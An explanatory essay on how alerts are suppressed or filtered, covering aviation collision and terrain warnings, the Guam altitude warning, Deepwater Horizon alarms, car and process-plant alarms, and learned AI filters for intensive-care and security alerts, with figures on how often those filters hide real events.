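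The takeoff inhibits on Boeing aircraft hold back cautions first and warnings only briefly, but in this case the system gave the less urgent alert and held back the more urgent one. The alert gave the crew the extra task of searching a dark sky for the other aircraft, without telling them how to avoid it. An instruction to climb can take less attention, because pilots can follow it without finding the other aircraft or working out an escape.

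### Why TCAS has a height limit

Some of the limits in TCAS are easy to justify. Below about 1,100 feet, the system stops telling pilots to descend because they could hit the ground. This reason doesn't apply to an instruction to climb. The helicopter was lower than the jet, so the jet's crew would probably have needed an instruction to climb or to stop descending.

The ban on all instructions at low height was meant to prevent nuisance alerts. When engineers set the limits, TCAS could not reliably detect whether another aircraft was in the air or on the ground, so aircraft waiting to take off triggered resolution advisories in those coming in to land. Newer transponders, the radio devices that report an aircraft's position, can also report whether it is on the ground. The NTSB notes that this made it possible to reduce these alerts, but nobody adjusted the limits.

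An invented example shows how much this can change the result of the delay test. Suppose that without a limit, pilots would receive 10,000 resolution advisories a year at low height. Aircraft on the ground trigger 9,990 of them, and one of the other ten prevents a collision. If each needless manoeuvre has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing an equally bad accident, the advisories cause about two accidents a year and prevent one, so the limit is justified.

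Now suppose the system can ignore aircraft on the ground. Only ten advisories remain, nine of them needless. They cause about 0.002 accidents a year and still prevent one, so the limit does far more harm than good. The result has reversed only because the system has better information, since the flying and the risk of each manoeuvre are unchanged.

The real case is less clear-cut because airborne aircraft also cause nuisance alerts. TCAS often issues resolution advisories during normal operations, including when one crew can see the other aircraft and is deliberately passing close to it. Around Reagan National, airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month between October 2021 and December 2024. Pilots received about 15 resolution advisories a month within ten nautical miles of the airport. If a lower limit produced an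 advisory in even one in ten of those encounters, it would add about 39 a month. Each could send an airliner back into crowded airspace for another approach, and pilots might come to distrust the advisories.

But the limit also makes the delay too long. An airliner descending at a typical rate of about 700 feet a minute takes about 77 seconds to descend its last 900 feet, and the traffic advisory came 20 seconds before the collision. Since the inhibit ends only if the aircraft lands or climbs away, it blocks the instruction altogether. *L*(*d*) is then the full loss from a collision that the instruction could have prevented.

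### What the simulations showed

The NTSB simulated several newer systems under the circumstances of the accident. ACAS Xa, the intended successor to TCAS II for airliners, uses models based on machine learning to estimate the probability of a collision, and can take into account the positions that other aircraft broadcast.

| Simulated change | Result |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with the present limits | Traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier, but still no resolution advisory |
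| ACAS Xa on the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision more than 90% lower |
| ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, on the Black Hawk | Risk of a near collision more than 50% lower, with no change to the jet's limits |
| Spoken traffic alerts with position, on the jet | Alerts 59 and 35 seconds before the collision |

The first two rows show the effect of the inhibit most clearly. A better model alone would have given the crew eight more seconds, but lowering the limit as well would probably have prevented the accident. An organisation that installs a more accurate AI system but keeps the old system's rules for suppressing alerts may therefore lose much of the benefit.

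The 90% figure applies to one accident and assumes the pilots would have followed the instruction. The NTSB thinks they probably would have, because the airline had trained them to obey a resolution advisory even if it conflicted with a controller's orders. But the simulation doesn't show how many needless instructions a 300-foot limit would produce at other airports, or how safely crews would carry them out so close to the ground. Earlier FAA simulations based on real encounters give some reason for optimism, since ACAS Xa produced 65% fewer alerts overall than TCAS II and improved safety by 20%.

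The spoken alerts with position could be another remedy, one that keeps the height limit. The first alert would have been "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending", almost a minute before the collision. The crew would have known where to look and had more time to look. This remedy is less certain than an instruction to climb, because the crew would still have had to find the helicopter at night and judge its path. But it should also cause fewer needless manoeuvres.

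The helicopter's pilots may also have had an early alert, from a tablet app that could have shown one 48 seconds before the collision. Their tablets were probably strapped to their thighs, below the instruments they were scanning, and the tablets' audio was not connected to their helmets. Nobody had inhibited the alert, but a crew flying low at night with night-vision goggles was very unlikely to notice it.

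### Recommendations and responses

In recommendation A-26-34, the NTSB asks the FAA to evaluate whether it can reduce the heights below which ACAS Xa holds back traffic and resolution advisories. If the FAA finds that it can do so safely, the NTSB asks it, in a further recommendation, to require the change on all aircraft that must carry TCAS. Evaluating the change first makes sense because the simulations give strong evidence about the harm the limit did in one accident but little about what it prevents elsewhere.

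The NTSB also wants the FAA to require ACAS X on both new and existing airliners. A lower limit would have no effect on airliners without it. Engineers completed the standard for ACAS Xa in 2018, but no airliner was using it when the NTSB published its report in January 2026. European regulators did not accept the standard until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they couldn't certify in Europe. The FAA has stopped certifying new TCAS designs, but manufacturers can keep producing existing ones indefinitely.

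The FAA dealt with the immediate danger in Washington by keeping aircraft apart instead. It restricted the airspace straight after the accident, and on March 14, 2025 it removed the relevant section of the helicopter route from its charts. It also banned the use of certain runways during some helicopter flights. Separating aircraft protects them better than any alert, but it works only where someone has recognised the danger. At other airports, the inhibit works as before.

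Progress on traffic information has been slower. In November 2024, two months before the accident, the FAA told the NTSB that its existing rules were adequate and that it would not require more equipment for receiving other aircraft's broadcasts. At the NTSB's hearing after the accident, an FAA official said the agency now supported requiring this equipment, both in new aircraft and in airspace where aircraft must already broadcast their position. The requirement was not yet in force when the report came out.

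### What an inhibit needs

The end of an alert's suppression shouldn't depend on a single measurement. The Boeing 757's fire bell returns at 400 feet or after 20 seconds, whichever comes first, so the crew hears it even if the aircraft climbs slowly or the height reading is wrong. Suppression that depends on height alone, as in TCAS, can outlast the emergency. An AI assistant that holds alerts until the user is no longer busy has the same weakness unless it also has a time limit.

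When the inhibit ends, the alert should return automatically if the hazard is still there. This is difficult because a hazard can destroy the sensor that detects it. On the A320, a fire can burn through both of an engine's detection loops, and for about five seconds it may appear to have gone out. The system is designed to treat the failure of both loops within five seconds as a fire and bring the warning back. An inhibit should likewise treat missing data as a reason to alert the crew.

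The designer also needs evidence that the hazard can wait. The safety evidence the FAA asks for when a system delays an alert also applies to inhibits. The agency recommends evaluating alerts alone and in combination, in realistic conditions and with pilots of varied experience. Combinations matter because a fault that can wait 20 seconds on its own may need attention sooner if a second fault occurs during the delay.

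That evidence can go out of date, as it did for TCAS when transponders improved. Writing down the reason for each inhibit makes it much easier to notice when that reason no longer applies. In an AI system, a new model or data source should prompt a recheck of every inhibit that the old system's errors justified.

People also need to know which alerts a system holds back and when. After the Washington accident, investigators asked five of the airline's pilots about the heights at which TCAS holds back its alerts. Only one gave the correct height for resolution advisories. A pilot who doesn't know about the limit may take the lack of an instruction to climb as a sign that the other aircraft is not a threat. The jet's display showed "TA ONLY" in yellow when the system could no longer give instructions, but a crew in the middle of a difficult landing might easily miss it.

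## Alerts switched off by people and organisations

Engineers set the rules for an airliner's alert inhibits in advance, but people also switch alerts off by hand, often for a good reason at the time. Problems usually arise when an alert stays off after the reason has gone, or when switching it off disables more than the person intended.

### Why people switch alerts off

The most common reason for switching off an alert is probably that it is a nuisance. An alert that has been useless all week will probably be useless tonight, and switching it off brings immediate relief. Any harm from a missed warning comes later, if at all, and may fall on someone else.

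Noise alone can be a reason to switch alerts off. Transport Canada's *Audio Alerts and Warnings* (2007) explains that passengers near the front of some aircraft can hear the cockpit alerts, which may frighten them needlessly. Companies have asked the regulator to let pilots mute the cockpit speakers.

Alerts and automatic shutdowns can also interrupt production. The crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had bypassed a system that cut off electrical power if the ventilation failed. Without ventilation, gas could reach a source of ignition. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), the chief electrician had heard that crews had kept this system switched off for five years, and that the company's other rigs did the same. Needless power cuts interrupt drilling, which gives crews a motive to bypass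 the system.

People also switch off more alerts than they need to because they have no milder control. Suppose a building has 30 smoke detectors, and one goes off whenever someone makes toast. Staff who can silence that detector for ten minutes lose very little protection, but if the only control is a master switch, they have to choose between the noise and having no smoke alarm at all.

### Terrain warnings in Alaska

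On October 2, 2016, a Cessna 208B on a scheduled flight to Togiak, Alaska, hit a mountain ridge, killing both pilots and the only passenger. The plane had a terrain warning system, which alerts pilots when they are too close to the ground. The NTSB's *Collision with Terrain* (2018) concludes that the pilots had probably switched the alerts off for most or all of the flight.

The operator, Hageland Aviation, let its pilots fly as low as 500 feet above the ground when they could see where they were going, but the system raised alerts below 700 feet, except near some airports. The aircraft flew between those two heights for most of the trip, so a crew that followed the rules would have heard alerts almost continuously. In the last four minutes, the aircraft climbed towards the ridge, probably in cloud, and struck it at about 2,300 feet above sea level.

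A single switch turned off the sound and lights for every terrain caution and warning. The manufacturer intended it mainly for airports missing from the system's database and told pilots not to use it in normal operations. Hageland had no written policy on the switch. Its managers said pilots could use it when they could see they were clear of terrain. A pilot on another Hageland flight that followed a similar route minutes later said her crew had also switched the alerts off, and she couldn't remember when they had switched them back on.

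Production pressure played at most a small part. The NTSB found no sign that the company pushed pilots to take unnecessary risks. However, low cloud often kept pilots who were navigating by sight from flying higher, so they could face a choice between flying below the alert threshold and not flying that way at all.

The managers' rule fails when the weather changes. In this accident and others that the NTSB investigated, pilots switched off the alerts while they could see the ground, then hit it after losing sight of it. They would have had to remember to switch the alerts back on just as the flight became difficult. A white lamp showed that the alerts were off, and Hageland's chief pilot thought it was very hard to ignore, but pilots who see it lit on most flights may stop noticing it.

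The alerts stayed off until someone pressed the switch again, even if a different pilot took over the aircraft. Suppose pilots need the alerts off for five minutes each time, but one time in 20 they forget to restore them and the alerts stay off for ten hours of flying. The alerts are then off for an average of about 35 minutes, and about 30 minutes of that is due to forgetting. If the system restored the alerts after ten minutes, the average would be just over five minutes.

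The NTSB asked the FAA to require equipment that doesn't leave the alerts off indefinitely. A time limit would help pilots who forget to turn them back on, but it would not solve the problem of long flights at 500 feet. Pilots on those flights would have to press the switch every few minutes, and would soon do it without thinking.

The alerts also might not have saved the Togiak flight. The crew would have heard useless alerts for most of the roughly 24-minute flight, and might well have ignored the one that mattered. The better remedy is an alert threshold that matches how people fly, and the FAA has since adopted a 500-foot threshold for new models of this equipment.

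The NTSB lists four earlier fatal crashes in Alaska, between 2010 and 2015, in which pilots had switched off their terrain alerts. These crashes don't show how much the practice raised the risk. Pilots at some Alaskan operators kept the alerts off most of the time, according to Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*, so the alerts must have been off on many safe flights too.

In March 2023, almost five years after the Togiak report, the FAA sent operators a notice titled *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS) Nuisance Alerts*. It warns that continuous nuisance alerts distract pilots and that routinely using the switch makes them complacent. It also says that some aircraft might not have hit the ground if the alerts had been on. The notice recommends that operators check whether their training covers the switch properly, but it isn't binding. Hageland had already gone further by adding a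 step to its approach and landing checklist for turning the alerts back on.

### The altitude warning at Guam

Radar software called the Minimum Safe Altitude Warning alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft is dangerously low, so that they can warn the pilots. It produced many nuisance alerts at Guam, so the FAA restricted the area in which it worked, switching off alerts outside that area for all controllers.

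According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff prepared new settings in March 1993 that limited the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. That ring covers about 3.6% of the area within 55 miles and excludes the part where aircraft come in to land. Staff at Guam, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre reportedly agreed to the change as a temporary measure until they found a better one, but nobody documented the agreement.

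The new settings took effect in February 1995. That July, evaluators noted that the warning was inhibited and said that the FAA had issued a notice to pilots, but investigators could not find one. In April 1996 the facility installed new software with the same settings, although they were meant to be temporary.

On August 6, 1997, Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747, crashed on its approach to Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The controllers' software gave no altitude warning because the aircraft was inside an area where the FAA had switched those warnings off. The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the captain, who briefed and flew the approach poorly, and to the other crew members, who failed to monitor him effectively. It named the FAA's decision to switch off the warnings as a contributing factor, along with inadequate training and the captain's fatigue.

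The FAA restored the warning on August 23, 17 days after the crash, with settings that reduced nuisance alerts to an average of 18 a day. That is still a burden, but the quick repair suggests that a tolerable compromise had been available during the two and a half years when the warning was off.

Controllers at other airports may also have had less protection than they thought. The FAA tested the warning from the air at 23 sites and found an inhibited area at Florence, South Carolina, that it had not known about. Until then, inspectors had not been required to check the warning when they approved a new radar. Unlike a pilot who switches off an alert and may later forget, a controller who starts work after the settings change may never know about it at all.

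### The general alarm on Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig off Louisiana, killing eleven people. That July, the rig's chief electronics technician, Michael Williams, told investigators that the general alarm had been in "inhibited" mode so that false alarms would not wake people at 3 a.m., Fox News' *Rig Worker* reported. He had asked about the settings in 2009, according to WBUR's *Worker* (2010), and he believed that a fully working system would probably have sounded an alarm before the explosion.

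The U.S. Coast Guard found that the crew routinely inhibited some gas detectors, but the crew did have warning during the blowout. The inhibited detectors still reported gas to the control panel, though they made no sound. Other detectors did sound, and the bridge received several gas alarms.

The people on watch therefore had information that the rest of the crew lacked. The rig's procedures called for a general alarm after two gas detectors had activated, and someone had to sound it by hand. According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Mobile Offshore Drilling Units* (2012), the bridge crew sounded the alarm only after two explosions. No one used the emergency system to shut down the engines, which could have ignited the gas. The crew had no training or procedures on when to use that system.

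The rig's owner, Transocean, denied that the alarm system was at fault. In a statement in Oil & Gas Journal's *Transocean criticizes USCG draft report on Deepwater Horizon*, it said the system was fully working and that the Coast Guard forbids general alarms triggered automatically by gas or smoke detectors. It argued that such alarms lead to injuries and that people eventually ignore them. This is a good argument against waking everyone every time a detector goes off, but it doesn't justify silencing detectors on the panel or leaving the watch without clear instructions.

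An earlier general alarm might not have saved the 11 who died. They were last seen working around the drill floor and the mud pumps, close to the escaping gas, and may have had little time to get away. But an earlier alarm could have helped some of the injured, many of whom were in the living quarters or the engine control room.

Another rig may have had a milder control. In a forum thread, *Deepwater Horizon alarms were switched off 'to help workers sleep'*, a former crew member recalls that the Deepwater Millennium gave the watch two minutes to acknowledge an alarm before the general alarm sounded. The crew therefore seldom had a reason to inhibit anything. This is one person's memory, but the design makes sense. If a rig had 100 false gas alarms a year and the watch acknowledged 98 of them in time, the crew would be woken twice instead of 100 times. If the watch was overwhelmed, the general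 alarm would sound without anyone having to remember to trigger it. However, someone could acknowledge a real alarm out of habit.

### Lane and speed warnings in cars

Drivers switch off warnings for much the same reasons as pilots do. A lane warning may beep when a driver moves over to give a cyclist more room, and a speed warning may rely on an old map or misread a sign. In 2016, researchers at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked 983 cars that owners had brought to dealers for service. Forward collision warnings were on in 93% of the cars that had them, but lane systems were on in 51%.

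The difference suggests that drivers judge each warning separately instead of rejecting them all. Those figures are now a decade old, and the institute has since found lane systems switched on in most cars, possibly because many newer systems steer gently or vibrate instead of beeping.

Since July 2024, new cars in the European Union must have a system that warns of speeding or helps to prevent it, and another that helps to keep the car in its lane. Drivers may switch off either system, but both must be on again the next time the car starts.

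The reset works well for a driver who switches off a warning because of roadworks, since the warning could otherwise stay off for years. It is less useful for someone who always dislikes the warning. A driver who makes four trips a day would have to switch it off almost 1,500 times a year, and would soon do so without considering the conditions. Some carmakers, including Renault, provide a button that restores the driver's preferred settings, which saves effort but makes it even easier to switch the warning off out of habit.

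To judge whether the reset is worthwhile, researchers would need to know how many trips drivers make with the warnings on and whether drivers respond to them. They could not learn either from the number of cars that have the equipment.

### Alarm states in process plants

Process plants have a more developed system for switching alarms off. ISA-18.2, the American standard for plant alarms, distinguishes three states according to why an alarm is off.

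| State | Example | Who authorises it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelved | A level alarm keeps switching on and off | The operator, within limits that the plant has set | Automatically after a set time, or earlier if the operator chooses |
| Suppressed by design | A low-flow alarm on a pump that staff have stopped on purpose | Engineers, who approve the logic in advance | Automatically when the condition ends |
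| Out of service | A faulty sensor is waiting for repair | A supervisor or another designated person, often with a written permit | Someone returns the alarm to service after the work |

Each plant writes its own detailed rules. For example, it may limit shelving to one shift and require a supervisor's approval for the most important alarms. Operators can list the alarms in each state, which is particularly useful at shift changes.

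*Shelving* suits a short-lived nuisance because the operator can do it at once and doesn't have to remember to undo it. An operator could still shelve the same alarm every day for a year. A plant can detect this by counting how often each alarm is shelved, and can then repair or redesign the ones shelved most often.

*Suppression by design* silences alerts automatically under preset conditions, as an airliner's takeoff inhibit does. The logic needs careful review because nobody decides each time whether to suppress the alert. If a signal that the pump has stopped switches off the low-flow alarm, a false signal could hide a real loss of flow.

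An *out-of-service* alarm may be off for weeks, so the plant may need a substitute, such as a portable gas detector or an hourly inspection. The extra approval gives someone a chance to ask for one.

In these terms, the terrain switch in Alaska resembled shelving without a time limit. The change at Guam was meant to be temporary, like shelving, but the FAA built it into the software, where it would last until someone rewrote the settings. On Deepwater Horizon, the crew kept detectors inhibited as a standing practice, which in a plant would call for a formal decision and probably some other protection. Developers who click "don't ask again" for a coding agent's shell commands also create an exception with no end date.

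### Silencing an alert without losing it

Several design features let people turn off a distracting alert and still find out about the hazard. The FAA recommends that when pilots inhibit an alert by hand, the cockpit should show a clear and unmistakable sign that it is inhibited for as long as that remains the case. The lamp in the Togiak aircraft did this, so a sign alone is evidently not enough if people see it all the time.

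A pilot may also clear a message from the screen to make room for new ones. The FAA says that if the fault is still there, the pilot should be able to recall the message and should have some way of knowing that the system has stored messages out of view.

The effort needed to silence an alert should depend on what the control does. Under the FAA guidance, pilots can cancel an ordinary caution by pressing its light, and the caution will sound again if the fault returns. Pilots need a stronger control when the alerting system itself has failed and keeps producing a distracting alert. The FAA wants that control out of easy reach so that nobody uses it by accident or out of habit.

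Transport Canada applies similar ideas to switches that mute cockpit speakers. The switch must never mute the pilots' headsets, and both pilots must wear them while the speakers are off. The sound must come back on after any loss of power, or if either pilot switches to an oxygen mask microphone, as is likely in an emergency. The switch must also silence the radios on the speakers, so pilots can't mute only the alerts. This probably makes it less tempting to use the switch just to get rid of an annoying alert.

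### Circuit breakers and other crude methods

One objection to strict controls is that they may lead people to silence alerts in worse ways. People may put tape over a loudspeaker or pull a circuit breaker, which cuts the power to equipment. Pulling a breaker may also disable other functions, and there is no timer to restore them.

Suppose a warning has an easy off switch, and pilots use it on 20 of every 100 flights. The manufacturer removes the switch, and most of those pilots put up with the noise. But on six of every 100 flights, the pilots pull a circuit breaker that cuts power to that warning and three others. The number of disabled warnings rises from 20 to 24, even though far fewer pilots have disabled anything.

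In 1987, a Northwest Airlines MD-82 took off from Detroit without its flaps set and crashed, killing 156 people. The warning that should have told the crew about the flaps had no electrical power. The accident shows that a crew may not notice when a warning has lost power. It isn't proof that people pull circuit breakers to silence warnings, because investigators couldn't determine whether someone had pulled the breaker or whether it had tripped or failed.

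Regulators partly accept the objection. Transport Canada warns that sounds quickly become counterproductive if pilots can't cancel them easily. The FAA does not accept pulling a circuit breaker as the primary way to stop a false alert, so the manufacturer has to provide a better one. European rules for lane-keeping systems require that drivers can easily silence the sound without disabling anything else, but that switching off the whole system takes several steps.

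The objection is therefore strong against making the sound hard to silence but weaker against making detection hard to disable, because someone who can silence an alert with one press has much less reason to pull the circuit breaker. If the same useless alert returns every few minutes, though, as it did for pilots at 500 feet in Alaska, being able to silence it won't satisfy them for long, and the manufacturer or operator has to correct the alert itself.

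## AI filters that decide which alerts are shown

A learned filter is a model that decides whether to show people each alert that another system raises. A manufacturer usually has to change the sensor or the rule behind a useless alert to fix it, whereas a filter leaves both unchanged. This appeals to hospitals and security teams because they can't redesign the monitors and detection tools they buy. But when a filter hides a real alert, the people who might have caught the mistake don't know there is anything to check.

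### How a learned filter works

The model trains on past alerts that people have labelled real or false. It scores each new alert using information such as signal quality, other measurements from the same patient or computer, and the outcomes of similar alerts. The software compares the score with one or more thresholds. If the score is the probability that the alert is real, a hospital might show alerts above 10% as usual, move those between 1% and 10% to a lower-priority list, and remove the rest. The harms of missed and false alerts, which determine when an alert is worth raising, also determine where to set these thresholds. Anthropic's classifier for coding agents handles permission requests in much the same way.

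A filter can't find anything that the original system missed. If a monitor detects 95% of real events and the filter keeps 98% of the correct alerts, the two together catch about 93%. The filter's benefit has to come from saving people time or improving their responses to the remaining alerts. For example, if nurses respond properly to 80% of true alarms and a filter hides 8% of them, the nurses need to respond properly to at least 87% of the rest for patients to be as safe as before.

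### Filters for heart monitors

In 2015, PhysioNet, which publishes medical recordings for research, ran a competition to reduce false heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care. The competition's data set had 1,250 recordings (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015, *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*). *A contrastive learning approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction* reports that the recordings came from four hospitals, using monitors from three manufacturers, and that a team of experts judged whether each alarm was true. The alarms covered five dangerous rhythms, including asystole (no heartbeat) and ventricular tachycardia.

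The competition penalised a suppressed true alarm five times as heavily as a false alarm that got through. The score was

(*TP* + *TN*) / (*TP* + *TN* + *FP* + 5*FN*),

where *TP* is the number of true alarms kept, *TN* the number of false alarms suppressed, *FP* the number of false alarms kept and *FN* the number of true alarms suppressed.

Winning entries suppressed 88% of false alarms and 8% of true ones, according to *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*. With another 30 seconds of data after the alarm, the figures were 80% and 1%. The table applies these rates to 100 alarms, assuming 40 are true.

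| | No filter | Immediate decision | Decision after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms suppressed | 0 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| False alarms suppressed | 0 | 52.8 | 48 |
| False alarms still shown | 60 | 7.2 | 12 |
| Competition score | 40% | 79% | 86% |
| False alarms avoided per true alarm lost | – | 16.5 | 120 |

The immediate filter is about twice as good as no filter by the competition's score. But if missing a true alarm is 100 times as bad as hearing a false one, as in the earlier illustration, the filter does more harm than good because it avoids only 16.5 false alarms for each true one it hides. The filter that waits thirty seconds is slightly better than no filter, before counting the harm of the delay, which is serious for a patient whose heart has stopped.

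The comparison also depends on what share of alarms are true. In the San Francisco units that Drew and colleagues studied, only about 11% of the checked alarms were true. At that rate, an equally accurate immediate filter would hide about 87 false alarms for each true one, and about half of the alarms it still showed would be true. That could well improve nurses' responses enough to justify the filter.

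A filter can also perform well overall but poorly on one type of alarm. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* describes an earlier algorithm, by Aboukhalil and colleagues, that checked heart-rhythm alarms against the patient's blood pressure. It suppressed 59.7% of the false alarms and no true ones, except for ventricular tachycardia, where it suppressed 9.4% of the true alarms. A hospital could use such a filter only for the other heart-rhythm alarms.

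Much of the later research relies on the same recordings. The review *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* found 28 papers on reducing false rhythm alarms, 20 of which came from the competition. Tests on recordings are a sensible first step, but they can't show whether nurses respond faster or fewer patients die. The case for learned alarm filters in intensive care is still weak without randomised trials on wards.

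### Filters for security alerts

Security teams have more experience with filters in live use. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 87 core studies, cites measurements from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. The survey defines the filter's task as missing as few attacks as possible while removing at least a set share of alerts. The typical target for working systems is to miss fewer than 2% of malicious alerts.

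Ndichu and colleagues describe the possible damage from a hidden attack as unbounded. Taken literally, this would rule out any filter that ever hides a real attack. A team that accepts a 2% miss rate has decided, perhaps without saying so, that the damage is finite and that saving analysts' time is worth the risk. The survey also found that few of the studies had tested their systems in real operations.

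In one of the larger live tests, the security company Sophos used a filter that predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025, *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*). Over six months, the filter processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. The estimated miss rate was 1.36%, which Turcotte and colleagues put at less than one wrongly closed alert a week for each customer. All but two of the security events behind the missed alerts also set off other alerts, so a missed alert did not usually mean a missed attack. Sophos was evaluating its own product, but the result is more informative than most because the filter was in real use.

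Newer filters use language models that can search a company's records before deciding whether to show an alert. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues tested five such designs on the same 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of which came from attacks. Some designs decided after a few searches, while others repeated the investigation or reviewed their own answers. Every design dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts. All five used GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, so newer models may do better.

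The designs often treated an empty search result as evidence that there was no attack. One of them dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when they returned something. An empty result may only mean that the model looked in the wrong place. Asking a model to review its own work didn't help. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

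Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third makes the final judgement. AIDA requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, and it made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. It missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. Analysts would have received 18.4% of all alerts, close to the share that were real. In a second simulation, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. The results are impressive, but the researchers designed both the system and the test.

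A learned filter can also do worse than chance. *CT0* (2026) describes a test in which analysts could review only a quarter of the groups of related alerts. A random choice would have kept about 25% of the groups linked to attacks, but the learned filter kept 6.0%. Giving priority to groups with more alerts kept 42.4%. The filter's input included little beyond the type of alert and a rough count, so the result doesn't show that learned filters perform badly in general. Ranking by count may also do well in simulations because attackers who scan a network set off many alerts at once. Still, a buyer should ask how a filter compares with a simple rule.

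The table collects the results that include both hidden alerts and missed real cases. "Hidden" means that no analyst would have seen the alert.

| Filter | Test | Alerts hidden | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos's filter | Live use, six months | 61% | 1.36% |
| Five language-model designs | Simulated network | 86% to 92% | 40% to 70% |
| AIDA | Same simulated network | 82% | 3.1% |
| Learned filter in *CT0* | Simulated networks | About 75% | 94% |
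| Agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026) | 794 test incidents | 31% | 2.9% |

The rows are not directly comparable. For Sophos, a "real case" is an alert that an analyst would have investigated, and many of those turn out to be harmless. The agent in *SIR-Bench* hid few alerts partly because 60% of its test incidents were real, a far higher share than a security team would normally see.

Some studies report only the benefit of filtering. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team of language-model agents had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent. Its main results do not give the share of real threats that the system missed. Without that share, the false-positive rate is not enough to judge a filter, because a filter that hid every alert would have a rate of zero.

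### Why average accuracy misleads

AIDA caught 97% of the attack alerts in its main test, but its performance varied sharply by type of attack.

| Type of attack alert | Caught | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a website for hidden folders | 124 | 126 |
| Scanning a website for weaknesses | 93 | 94 |
| Scanning for services on the network | 0 | 3 |
| Gaining administrator rights | 1 | 2 |

The first two types make up 98% of the attack alerts, so they almost entirely determine the average. Only two alerts were for intruders gaining administrator rights, who are usually much more dangerous than those still looking for a way in. AIDA could have missed both and still caught 96% overall. Five alerts are too few to measure AIDA's weakness on the rare types or to justify trusting it with them.

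Even a perfect record may say little about a rare event. If a filter's true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent real events without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the upper end of a 95% confidence range when a test finds no misses. After 300 real events without a miss, the true miss rate could still be 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, a team would need about 3,000 real events.

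Severe events are usually rare, so testing a filter on them takes longest. A hospital unit with two true alarms a month for a certain deadly heart rhythm would need more than 12 years to collect 300. The filter also has few examples to learn from, which makes mistakes more likely. A manufacturer can pool data from many hospitals, but it has to assume that the filter works equally well in all of them.

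The rule also assumes that the events are independent. In San Francisco, one patient produced 45% of the alarms that Drew and colleagues checked. A filter that correctly handles one true alarm from a patient will probably do the same for that patient's next one, so 300 true alarms from ten patients are much weaker evidence than 300 from 300 patients.

A small sample can show that a filter is unsafe more easily than it can show that a filter is safe. If a filter misses three independent events out of three, its true miss rate is very probably above a third. AIDA's three missed scanning alerts came from one simulated attack, so they may not be independent, and this calculation would overstate the evidence against it. But a team that saw this result should at least keep showing scanning alerts until it has tested more of them.

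### Learning from tired people

Developers need labelled alerts to train a filter, and analysts' past decisions are the easiest labels to get. Suppose analysts receive 1,000 alerts of one type, of which 50 are real, and they have become so used to this type that they dismiss 15 of the real ones. A filter that copies their decisions perfectly will hide 30% of the real alerts, and developers who test it against those decisions will find no errors.

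Analysts' random lapses do less damage than their shared habits to a filter trained on their decisions. If each analyst occasionally dismisses a real alert at the end of a long shift, the training data will still include many similar alerts that other analysts investigated, and the filter may learn to show them all. It could then be more reliable than any one analyst. But if all the analysts ignore every alert from a particular tool, the filter has no examples of anyone investigating those alerts.

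Sophos's filter depends heavily on what analysts have done recently, including how often they investigated similar alerts over the past day, week and month. This helps it adapt quickly when a new threat appears, but if analysts neglect one type of alert for a month, the filter is likely to give that type lower scores. Analysts then see fewer of these alerts and have fewer chances to correct the mistake.

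To guard against this loop, Sophos doesn't retrain the filter on alerts that the filter has closed, and it sends analysts a sample of the alerts that the filter would otherwise have closed. The filter therefore doesn't learn from its own decisions. It can still learn the analysts' bad habits, which could also distort the 1.36% miss rate because analysts judged that sample too.

The heart-rhythm competition avoided most of this problem by having experts review the recordings. Expert review is slow and expensive, so a hospital might reserve it for alarms where the filter and the nurses disagree, plus some that both dismissed. Outcomes can also provide labels. If a patient's heart stopped ten minutes after a dismissed alarm, someone should review that label, even if the nurse was confident at the time.

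### When conditions change

A filter can be confidently wrong about something new. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) tested models that read requests to a website and decide which need closer examination. They trained each model on several families of attack but left one out. One left-out family was path traversal, in which an attacker tries to obtain files from outside a website's public folders.

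When the ModernBERT model was trained without examples of path-traversal attacks, it flagged between 50% and 81% of them across ten training runs, with at most 5% of harmless requests flagged. When its training included path traversal, it flagged nearly all of the same attacks. Without that training, it gave 37% to 60% of them less than a 5% chance of being attacks, so a rule that shows people only the uncertain cases would have hidden many of them.

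Two commercial models that the researchers had not trained passed on at least 97.6% of every attack family. This suggests that broad training can help with new attacks, but these attacks were publicly known and may have been in the models' training data, which their makers don't disclose.

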